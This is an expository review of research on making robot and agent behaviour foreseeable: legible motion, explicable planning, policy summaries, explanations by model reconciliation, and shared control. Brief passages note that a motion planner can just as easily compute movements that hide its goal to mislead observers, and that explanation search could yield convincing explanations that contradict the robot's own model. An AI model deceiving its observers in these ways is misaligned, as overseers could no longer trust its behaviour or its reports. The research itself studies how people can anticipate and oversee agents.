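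The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. With two goals, the score is 0.63 if the observer assigns the correct goal a probability of 0.5 until halfway through the movement and is certain of it from then on. If the observer becomes certain after a quarter of the movement, the score is 0.78.

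To produce legible motion, the planner starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The result is exaggerated motion, a standard animation technique that nobody programmed into the planner.

The table compares the two paths in the example with a much wider detour, through (3, 1).

| Path to the right-hand goal | Probability of that goal at the point named | Extra length | Predictability relative to the straight path |
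|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (0.25, 1) | 0.54 | 0% | 1 |
| Through (1, 1) | 0.65 | 7% | 0.75 |
| Through (3, 1) | 0.80 | 64% | 0.07 |

A wider detour to the right makes the right-hand goal more probable because the formula compares the listed goals only with each other. The detour makes the path less efficient for reaching either goal, but especially the left-hand one. A planner that maximises legibility alone can therefore make the motion more and more unpredictable. A real observer would start to consider possibilities outside the formula, such as that the robot has broken down or is going somewhere else. To prevent this, Dragan and Srinivasa limit the path's cost to β. They call the paths within this limit a trust region because they trust their model of the observer for those paths.

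### What people inferred from real movements

To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a character reaching for one of two objects placed close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out. Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched that path. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

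The path that scored as more predictable under the model matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The more legible path scored higher on a measure that gave zero for a wrong guess and more points for an earlier correct guess. It averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable path and 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were small, and the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in each case.

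The predictability result did not hold for HERB, so the researchers asked five new people how they expected it to reach, and all five gave different answers. One thought the hand was so big it would knock over the other object, another expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and a third thought HERB would push against the other object as a prop. The straight path was the most efficient only by a standard that these observers didn't share.

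A second experiment used the dot to test seven values of β, the ceiling on cost, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility improved as the ceiling rose to 40 and then levelled off, though the researchers had expected it to fall. At the highest ceiling, 320, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right at a ceiling of 40 than at 0 or 320. At 320 they were also more likely to think the robot was going for neither object.

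In these experiments people only watched videos. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work with a physical robot and compared legible, predictable and purely functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without collisions. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Functional motion could disrupt coordination, which made the work less efficient and lowered people's opinion of it. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan adds that predictable and legible motion increased people's trust and comfort, although more trust isn't necessarily better calibrated.

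A later study found no such benefit for people who supervise a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each watch a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and to push it back on course when necessary. The arm moved predictably, legibly or in a deliberately misleading way, and without correction it would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of attempts. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the arm needed correcting.

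With ten people in each of the six conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Timing may also help explain the result, because when the motion was legible or predictable, people stepped in only after the arm had covered an average of 84% to 96% of its route. By then the goal would have been fairly obvious either way. An early clue helps only someone who acts on it early, such as a partner reaching for the other cup.

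### Crowded scenes and rival scores

Other roboticists have proposed legibility scores, usually testing each on movements from its own planner. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten scores on the same movements. They designed eight robot arm movements by hand and showed each of 640 people the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of one movement, asking each time which of three objects the arm would pick up. They then checked how closely each score tracked the share of correct guesses.

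Most correlations were around 0.5 in size. The best score had an unfair advantage, because computing it involves asking people to guess the goal. Several others had negative correlations, so they tended to be lower for movements that people found easier to read. These scores penalised long paths, but people guess the goal better when they have seen more of the path.

In a second test, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated movements from one of three camera angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten scores don't account for it. The score from Dragan and her co-authors wrongly rated the straighter movement as more legible. Two movements are too few to reject a score, but the result shows that a planner can maximise a legibility score and still confuse the people watching.

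Most tests also use tidy scenes with two or three objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robots reach for one of 5 objects in a row or one of 20 crowded together. The study compared two motion planners. One was a version of the method that did best overall in the comparison by Wallkotter and colleagues, excluding the score based on human guesses. The other was new and treated the target as attracting the robot's hand and every other object as repelling it. Clutter made both planners' movements significantly harder to read. The planners did about equally well in the tidy scene, but the new one did better in the crowded scene, an advantage that testing only the tidy scene would have missed. Participants found sharp turns and sudden stops confusing, and many asked for straight lines.

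The formula shows one reason why crowding makes motion less legible. Adding a third goal at (3, 4) to the earlier example makes the robot's target the middle one. At (0.25, 1) on the straight path, the target is the most probable of the three goals, at 0.36. At (1, 1) on the exaggerated path, the new goal is the most probable, at 0.46, and the target is at 0.35. The detour that distinguished the target from the goal on its left now suggests the goal on its right. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same with their own planner. The most legible path to a goal in the middle was the predictable one.

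Recent planners can vary how much they exaggerate a motion, or exaggerate only when it helps. They use diffusion models, which learn from examples to turn random noise into a usable path, step by step. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) labels its training paths on a scale from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible), and users can then request any level in between. At the most legible setting, the planner did about as well as the best earlier diffusion method and always reached its target.

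*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that decides when to exaggerate a robot's motion. It draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal falls inside, the robot takes a more expressive path, and otherwise it takes an efficient one. In tests on an arm and a wheeled robot, this made motion more legible in ambiguous scenes without wasting effort in clear ones.

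Both groups measured legibility with formulas, such as how far the path stays from the wrong goal, instead of asking people to guess the robot's goal. Given the comparison by Wallkotter and colleagues, these measurements are weak evidence that observers would understand the robots better. But legible motion wastes time and energy when the goal is already obvious, and exaggerating only when necessary addresses that problem.

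Shi and colleagues suggest that ambiguous motion could be useful against an adversary. Dragan's thesis extends the formula to deception, gestures, and robots that infer the goal of the person steering them. A planner that can calculate which movement will reveal its goal can also calculate which will hide it. Legible motion is therefore good evidence of an agent's goal only if the observer has another reason to think the agent isn't trying to mislead them.

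### Planning around what people expect

Observers may also misjudge what a robot can do. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) imagine a robot that carries food from a restaurant kitchen to two booths. The customers expect it to pass between two tables. It can't, so it goes around them. This is the most efficient route available to it, but it looks odd to the customers.

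Explicable planning deals with such mismatches by using two models, one of the task as the robot faces it and one of the task as the observer imagines it. The observer's model yields a set of expected plans, and a robot's plan π is inexplicable to the extent that it differs from the nearest of them:

IE(π) = min δ(π, π′), taken over all expected plans π′,

where δ measures the distance between two plans. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest IE among those the robot can carry out and breaks ties by choosing the cheapest. In their experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues used a distance that grows exponentially with the difference between the two plans' costs, as the observer would count them. If the observer thinks the robot's plan is impossible, the distance is infinite.

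Acting as people expect can take the robot extra effort every time, and in the restaurant it is impossible. The owner could instead put two barriers by the tables to show customers that the way between them is closed, so they would expect the robot to go around. The owner pays for the barriers once, while the robot's odd route surprises customers on each delivery, though less each time. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that each surprise counts 90% as much as the one before, so ten deliveries add up to about 6.5 first-time surprises. With the costs they chose, their program left the room unchanged for a single delivery and added the barriers for ten.

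The method was also tested on three standard planning problems. In one, the robot stacks blocks, and the observer wrongly believes that it can pick up several at once. The program's changes made the robot's behaviour 85% less inexplicable but its plans about 10% longer. In another, the observer wrongly expects the robot to move diagonally across a grid. Ruling out diagonal moves in the observer's model cut inexplicability by 59% without adding work for the robot, because only the observer's expectation had to change. In a delivery problem, the changes forced the driver to get out of the truck more often. With 50 repetitions, this extra work outweighed the observer's surprise, which fades with repetition, so the program made no changes. The observers in these tests were models, so the percentages don't show how surprised real people would be.

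Behaviour can be explicable without being useful. A robot locked in a cage does what everyone expects but gets nothing done. Explicable behaviour can also be a problem for trust. If a robot goes out of its way to meet people's mistaken expectations, they have no chance to discover the mistake and may later rely on the robot to do something it can't. The barriers avoid this problem because they correct the customers' belief, as an explanation from the robot might.

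### Where these methods break down

Every method here depends on knowing what the observer expects, and the five answers about HERB show how hard that is. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call it "convenient but restrictive" to assume that robot and observer assign the same costs to movements. They propose learning people's expectations from the movements people demonstrate and from when people step in to correct the robot. A movement that nobody corrects would count as acceptable to people.

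The study by Wang and colleagues shows a difficulty with learning from corrections. People failed to correct 11% of the mistakes that the less competent robot was about to make, but 3% of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections to 10% of the competent robot's good attempts and 2% of the less competent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, people could correct a movement by one robot and accept the same movement from another because of the robots' reputations, and a system that learned from corrections would have to allow for this.

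People can also learn a robot's habits. Dragan and Srinivasa report early results in which familiarity helped people predict a robot's movements, but the benefit was severely limited, especially when the movements were less natural.

More observers bring more expectations and viewpoints. A swing to the right is obvious to someone facing the robot but may be hard to see from the side. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues mention a planner by Faria, Melo and Paiva that looks for the best movement for a whole group. Its designers tested it with videos of a tidy simulated scene. In a crowded kitchen, a movement chosen as a compromise for the group might be unclear to everyone.

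The formula also needs a list of possible goals and a cost for reaching each. These are easiest to supply when the goals are places. In an example from Pagliarani and colleagues, an arm carrying a cup may be about to hand it over or set it down. A mobile robot that hesitates may be yielding, working out a new route or failing. They recommend adding other signals when movement does not make the robot's intention clear, and having the robot yield or ask if doubt remains.

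A program that handles refunds does not move through space. Explicable planning could still apply to it in principle, since a plan is a sequence of actions, but the program's early actions may reveal very little about its goal. Opening a customer's file is an efficient first step whether the program is going to pay a refund, reject the claim or copy the customer's card details.

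## Helping people foresee an agent's choices in situations they have not watched

Someone who watches a refund program open a customer's file learns little about how it will treat a customer who claims twice in one week. To predict that, they need to know the program's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation. An agent that learned its policy by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, usually has no written rules to read, and it may face far more situations than anyone could watch. Researchers therefore show people a few selected situations, or try to correct people's mistaken beliefs about the task.

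### Choosing what to show

A policy summary is a short selection of an agent's behaviour that is meant to convey the whole policy. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select situations by how much the agent's choice matters. Many learning agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

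I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Suppose an agent has three possible actions. If their values are 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the state has an importance of 0.2, and it hardly matters what the agent does. If the values are 10, 9 and −50, the importance is 60, and a viewer would learn much more from seeing the agent's choice.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments. They showed each moment in a 40-step clip so that viewers could see what came before and after it. The five most important moments may be nearly identical, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

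The three agents played Ms. Pac-Man after training for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively. People watched clips of two agents without seeing the scores and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but made no significant difference to the other two comparisons.

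Clips from the start of play especially misled people comparing the weakest agent with the strongest. The strongest seemed to take more risks early on, so some people expected it to be eaten first. Anyone who watches a new agent from the start until they run out of time could make the same mistake.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people can't tell what a summary has left out.

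A summary can miss dangerous states. If one comes up in one game in a thousand, there is only about a 5% chance that 50 simulated games will include it. The importance score also relies on the agent's own estimates of its actions' values. A badly trained agent might value its actions in the dangerous state at 10, 9.9 and 9.8 when their true values are 10, 9 and −50. Its summary would then omit the situation in which it is liable to blunder, and would unintentionally make the agent look better than it is. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

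Summaries can also hide the difference between two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects. Someone choosing between them would learn more from the states where the agents act differently.

### States where the agent must get it right

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

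max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose. The two states in the earlier example score 0.1 and about 20.3. Using the average makes the score less sensitive to a single absurd option. If a car has 199 steering actions worth 10 and one worth −50, this score is 0.3, while the HIGHLIGHTS score is 60.

Under a second definition, which needs only the policy, a state is critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. This works only if the agent is indifferent when its choice doesn't matter, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can while still doing the task well.

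People are meant to compare the agent's critical states with their own. They may see it choose the wrong action, or treat a harmless situation as critical, as when a car always stops at an empty pedestrian crossing. They may also notice that a state is missing, but this is harder because they have to guess from a few examples what else the agent treats as critical.

The first study tested how 72 people reacted to such errors in the video game Pong. Some saw one of five invented sets of critical states, each with at most one error. Others learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. A wrong action sharply reduced people's trust, but a missing or unnecessary critical state did not significantly reduce it. Almost half of the people who saw a set with no errors still said they would take over in a critical state similar to one they had seen the agent handle.

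In the second study, the researchers trained two policies to drive in a simulator. The policies crashed at similar rates, every 700 and 640 time steps on average, but the second policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical states each, in a minute of continuous driving, or in randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in several situations. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference.

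Critical states helped people distinguish two agents with similar records, but they also made people less inclined to take over from either agent, which could be dangerous with the worse one. Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about an agent that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike its training.

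### Teaching an agent's objective by example

A person who knows what an agent is trying to achieve can work out its choices in situations that nobody showed them. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose examples for this purpose. Their simulated car had an objective made up of several features, such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerated, each with a weight. If θ is a possible set of weights, an observer who sees n examples of the car's driving should update their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

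P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ).

The program searches for traffic situations in which the car's behaviour would most raise the probability an observer assigns to the true weights. Suppose the observer thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious or assertive. If it changes lanes on an empty road, they learn nothing, because either kind of car would do the same. Now suppose another car is in the next lane, and the observer thinks an assertive car would cut in front of it 90% of the time and a cautious one 20% of the time. Seeing the car cut in raises the probability that it is assertive from 50% to 82%.

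A perfect observer needed only one example in the experiment, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of an imperfect observer. In the most successful one, the observer rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a path far from the one shown.

The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants predicted the car's path in six new situations, choosing from four options in each. Their scores depended on both accuracy and confidence. Participants scored significantly higher after seeing examples chosen for the best imperfect observer than after seeing the single example chosen for a perfect one. But their scores were not significantly higher than those of another group, which saw eight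 random situations. The number of examples made almost no difference.

Scores depended much more on whether people had seen both ways the car might handle a situation. People who had seen it merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it would always merge in front, and they did worse on a test of merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers included every strategy at least once, their chosen examples beat random ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, before correction for multiple comparisons).

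People may also reason differently from the way the program models them. Some might infer an agent's goal, while others expect it to repeat what it did in a similar situation. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that summaries worked less well when they were based on the wrong kind of reasoning. In their study of people, participants' reasoning varied with the context, so one summary may not suit every task.

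### Newer ways to describe a policy

Explaining whole policies is still "a less mature area", according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026). One recent approach uses a language model to summarise the policy. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) studied seven agents in small grid worlds, turning 50 episodes of each agent's behaviour into text and having GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, describe the patterns. The descriptions covered about 81% of the points experts made about the same agents, and the experts endorsed about 82% of what the descriptions contained, counting partial matches as half. One description included a wall-checking habit that none of the experts recognised.

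In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred summaries written by a language model to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but the written summaries gave them no significant advantage in matching a summary to one of three agents. Some people liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. Those reasons were guesses, because the model had only a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. A better model might produce better guesses, but it would be working from the same log.

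High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people predict an agent. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) instead tested whether people could identify the goal of a game-playing agent. They were right 53% of the time with one kind of explanation. With another, which highlights the parts of the screen the agent responds to, they consistently mistook one goal for another. Such highlights help only if the features people think matter for each goal are the ones the agent's neural network uses.

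A summary can also mislead by averaging. *CausalXRL* (2026) tested diagrams of what influences an agent's actions, and one participant remarked that overall effects can be misleading when a feature works differently in different situations. For example, high speed might make a car more likely to brake near a junction but less likely to brake on an open road. Averaging the two could make speed seem to have no effect.

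Teams of agents present a similar problem. For example, two robots that tidy three shelves might each start with the left shelf on 40% of days and with each of the others on 30%, but never start with the same shelf on the same day. A summary of each robot's most likely behaviour would show both starting with the left shelf, which never happens. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes summaries of joint behaviour that avoid this mistake. In a study with 20 people, participants answered questions about how the agents coordinated better with these summaries.

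Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, work out how far a single action generalises rather than summarising a whole policy. Their program finds the connected set of nearby states in which the agent would do the same thing, and the smallest changes that would make it do something else. For example, it might show that a delivery robot that stops for a pedestrian two metres away would have kept going had the pedestrian been three metres away. The search is exact, so it avoids the errors of a simplified copy of the agent. But it covers only the neighbourhood of a state someone has thought to ask about, and it requires a world that divides into distinct states.

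### Correcting a person's picture of the task

People can also mispredict an agent because they are wrong about the world. The robot waiter in the previous section surprised customers because they thought it could pass between two tables. Explicable planning would make the robot act as they expect wherever possible. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the robot's plan and corrects the person's model of the task.

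An explanation, in their sense, is a set of changes to that model. It is complete if the robot's plan π becomes optimal in the changed model M′:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′),

where C(π, M′) is what the plan costs in the changed model and C*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. The program looks for the complete explanation with the fewest changes. All the changes must agree with the robot's own model.

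Suppose a hospital robot can reach the pharmacy through the corridor in 5 minutes, through the courtyard in 6 or through the loading bay in 8. Rubble has blocked the corridor and the courtyard, so the robot goes through the loading bay. A nurse who doesn't know about either blockage wonders why.

| What the robot tells the nurse | Quickest route in the nurse's model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor, 5 minutes |
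| The corridor is blocked | Courtyard, 6 minutes |
| The courtyard is blocked | Corridor, 5 minutes |
| Both are blocked | Loading bay, 8 minutes |

The smallest complete explanation mentions both blockages. It leaves out a flooded storeroom in another wing, even if the robot knows about it, because the flood doesn't affect this trip. The nurse can now predict that the robot will go through the loading bay again tomorrow, but its next trip to the other wing may be as puzzling as this one was.

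A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns something new. The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm automatically lowers the body. Someone who learns only that the arm must be tucked in will understand why the robot does it, but if they later find out that the body must be lowered too, they may think the robot has skipped a step. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid after such discoveries. Even short explanations can take a long time to find. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

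*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up to a paper with the same main title, tested the idea on people with maps of a disaster site. Twenty-two people played the robot and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most matched the smallest complete explanation.

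Another 27 people played the robot's supervisor and judged whether its routes were the best available. They could give up a few points for an explanation, and those who did usually judged correctly. Most also said they trusted the robot more. But the robot could follow every route in the study, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would help people spot an impossible plan.

In the same study, the robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed explanations of 2.5 changes, while the routes that people expected cost 16. People still asked for an explanation of the expected routes about a third of the time, perhaps because checking a route by eye is hard.

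The method depends on the robot knowing what the person believes, and both papers assume that it does. If the hospital robot wrongly assumes that the nurse has heard about the courtyard, it will mention only the corridor, and the nurse will still expect a shorter route. People may also prefer one of several equally short explanations, as *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes, so the robot can't choose between them just by counting changes. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that if changes didn't have to match the robot's own model, the same search could produce convincing explanations that contradict that model.

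### Showing what a robot cannot do

A robot that fails to lift a cup may stop with its hand on the cup, and an onlooker may not realise it was trying to lift anything. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements to show both what a robot is attempting and why it can't succeed. The robot keeps its hand on the heavy cup and raises its elbow, as if straining. It then lowers the elbow and repeats the movement twice.

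To show what the robot is trying to do and what is stopping it, the program looks for a movement in which the rest of the body moves as the hand would have moved, while the hand stays where it got stuck. A more obvious method, copying the joint angles of a successful lift, lowered the elbow. The chosen method also produced recognisable attempts to push an immovable shelf and open a locked cabinet. In a user study, it conveyed the goal and the obstacle better than repeatedly reaching for the object did, and it made people more willing to work with the robot again.

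Kwon and colleagues hope such movements will help people judge what else a robot can do. Someone who has seen it strain at a full cup might not ask it to lift a heavy pan. But the method covers only tasks in which the hand can't move any further. The robot also has to detect that it is stuck, so the method gives no warning of failures the robot doesn't detect, such as the blunder that a badly trained agent's summary would leave out.

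### Air traffic controllers watching two agents

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) found in a preliminary study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, that professionals judge an agent against their own idea of good work. Air traffic controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. The agents issued clearances, which are instructions to change height or heading.

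When the controllers selected an aircraft, both agents' displays marked the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. The displays also listed recent clearances. Hawk follows rules and doesn't plan beyond its next clearance. Falcon plans for all the aircraft together, and its display showed those plans as lines on the map.

Marking the relevant aircraft helped the controllers work out why an agent acted as it did. Hawk, for instance, treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers could see that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. But they were baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to a flight that they would have let navigate for itself.

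Hawk was generally easier to follow. The controllers valued seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said it was "a lot to interpret". Hawk's simplicity is also a risk, because controllers may read a plan into its series of clearances when it has none, and then expect it to follow that plan.

Early failures had a lasting effect on trust. One controller said that after an agent failed to carry out an early plan for two aircraft, "you become a lot more negative", and that the feeling grew when the agent failed again. Controllers could understand an agent and consider it safe but still not trust it, because it didn't control traffic as they thought a professional should. Procter and colleagues collected comments but did not score predictions, so it is unclear whether the displays helped controllers foresee an agent's next clearance.

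## Shared control between a person and a machine

A driver whose car also steers shares control of every turn, whereas the air traffic controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon had no part in the agents' decisions. The driver and the car therefore have to predict each other. The car has to infer where the driver wants to go from small movements of the wheel, and the driver has to predict how the car will add to those movements. Each also adapts to the other. If someone in a self-steering wheelchair expects it to swerve left around a table, they may push the joystick right to compensate, and the software may infer that they want to go right.

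### Ways of dividing control

A person and a computer can control a device at the same time or take turns. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, trace this distinction to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots. They use "shared control" only for simultaneous control and call taking turns "traded control", although "shared control" can also be used more broadly to cover both.

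Simultaneous control has two main forms. In blended control, a computer mixes the person's command with its own and sends the result to the device. In haptic shared control, a motor pushes on the steering wheel or joystick, so the person feels the machine's contribution.

| Arrangement | What the device obeys | How the person learns what the machine is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Blended control | A mixture of both commands | Mostly by watching the device move |
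| Traded control | Whichever side is in charge at the time | From displays and alarms |
| Haptic shared control | The position of a control that both sides push | By feeling the machine's force |

When a person and a machine trade control, the person can attend to something else while the machine works. Abbink and colleagues think trading may be preferable when the machine can recognise every situation in which it needs help and alert the person in time. They favour simultaneous control where conditions can suddenly exceed what the machine can handle, because it should keep the person aware of what the machine is doing. They admit that solid evidence for this advantage is lacking. Researchers, themselves included, have usually compared shared control with manual control.

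### The blending rule

Many ways of helping a person steer a robot arm follow a single rule, as Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed:

action = (1 − a) × human input + a × machine input.

The arbitration value, a, runs from 0, which gives the person full control, to 1, which gives it to the machine. Suppose the person pushes left and the machine pushes right, each with a strength of 1, and a = 0.6. Counting right as positive, the action is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The device moves slowly right while the person pushes left, and someone who didn't know about the machine's input might think the joystick was broken.

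At a = 0.5 the two inputs cancel and the device stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can always escape this by pushing differently, unless the machine cancels every input they could make. Here, pushing left at 2 would move the device left at 0.5.

To choose its own input, the machine infers the person's goal from their commands, much as an onlooker infers a robot's goal from its movement, and plans a path there. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that a should rise with the machine's confidence in this guess. One simple measure of confidence is

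c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 centimetres away. A timid system gives more help as c rises but never takes over completely. An aggressive one takes charge as soon as c passes a threshold.

Eight students tried both systems on a robot arm that they controlled by moving their own arms. They had to grasp the farther of two objects, which was sometimes easy to reach and sometimes at the limit of what the controls allowed. In half the task types, the researchers gave the robot the correct goal. In the others, the robot treated the nearer object as the goal until the person's movements brought them closer to the other one.

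Tasks took 30 seconds longer on average when the robot's guess was wrong, and the timid system did significantly better in those cases. When the guess was right and the task was hard, every participant was faster with the aggressive system. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive system saves time overall only if fewer than 16% of its guesses are wrong. The reliance rule then implies that a wrong guess added about five times as much time as a right one saved.

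People usually preferred the faster system for the task. On easy tasks, though, some chose the timid system even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. One participant said that assistance was good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing". Others followed the aggressive robot's movements with their own arm without realising that it had taken over. They were satisfied with the result but could hardly have judged how much they were relying on the machine.

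Task difficulty may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people prefer automation or manual control. In one study, people wanted the machine to do everything after they had clicked on a goal, but the task was hard and automation saved a lot of time. People preferred manual control in another study, where the tasks were easier and automation saved little time. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

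A machine can also infer the wrong goal with high confidence because the person's actual goal isn't on its list. It will then help them towards whichever listed goal best fits their movements. A safer design checks whether any listed goal explains those movements well, and gives the person full control if none does.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that waits until it is sure of the goal gives little help at the start, when the person may be heading for any of several objects. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, describe one that plans for every possible goal at once. It works out what each movement would cost for each goal, including the rest of the journey, and weights these costs by the goals' probabilities:

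expected cost of a movement = Σ P(goal) × cost of the movement for that goal.

Suppose a cup is ahead to the left and a canteen ahead to the right. Moving forward has a penalty of 8 whichever one the person wants, while moving left has a penalty of 7 if they want the cup and 12 if they want the canteen. If both are equally likely, the average penalty is 8 for moving forward and 9.5 for moving left. The system therefore moves the arm forward without knowing which object the person wants. It moves the arm left only once the probability that the person wants the cup passes 80%.

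Computing a plan that accounts exactly for how the system's uncertainty will change is too hard, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. It assumes that the system will learn the person's goal right after its next movement, so the system gains nothing by moving against the person just to see how they react. The method also penalises departures from the person's command.

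The system infers the person's goal only from their commands. If it also used the arm's movements, which it partly controls, its own help would count as evidence for its guess, and its confidence in that guess would keep growing.

Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up three objects with this planning system and with blending. They were significantly faster with the planning system and gave it less input. But on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer planning), their average rating was 2.9. With so few people, the preference for blending was not statistically significant, but Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the faster system. One participant complained that it "did things that I was not expecting".

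People also used the system in different ways. Some of those who liked it let it do most of the task and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the system. Its model of the user fits neither group, because it assumes that people steer as if they were getting no help. One participant disliked the system at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Javdani and colleagues suggest that more training or an explanation might have had the same effect on others, but they did not test this.

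### Making assistance easier to foresee

According to Abbink and colleagues, the person and the machine in a well-designed system can each perceive how the other is changing its intended action before the device's movement reveals it. For instance, a wheelchair that plans a turn should announce it early enough for the user to overrule it.

Haptic shared control uses force to let a person feel what the machine recommends. In a car, for example, a motor can act like a spring, pulling the steering wheel towards the machine's recommended angle. If the spring pulls with 0.2 newton metres per degree and the machine recommends 10 degrees to the right while the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton metres to the right. The pull shows the direction and size of the disagreement. The driver can give way or resist, and the car follows the wheel in either case. With blended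 control, a person pushing left would discover the disagreement only when the device went right.

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) write that mixing a person's inputs with a machine's makes a vehicle respond differently to the same command at different times. They expect this to weaken a pilot's sense of how the aircraft handles, which the pilot will need if the automation fails. In one driving study they cite, haptic guidance improved lane-keeping by at least 30% and reduced visual demand on drivers by about 29%. They found little evidence about long-term effects such as overreliance and loss of skill.

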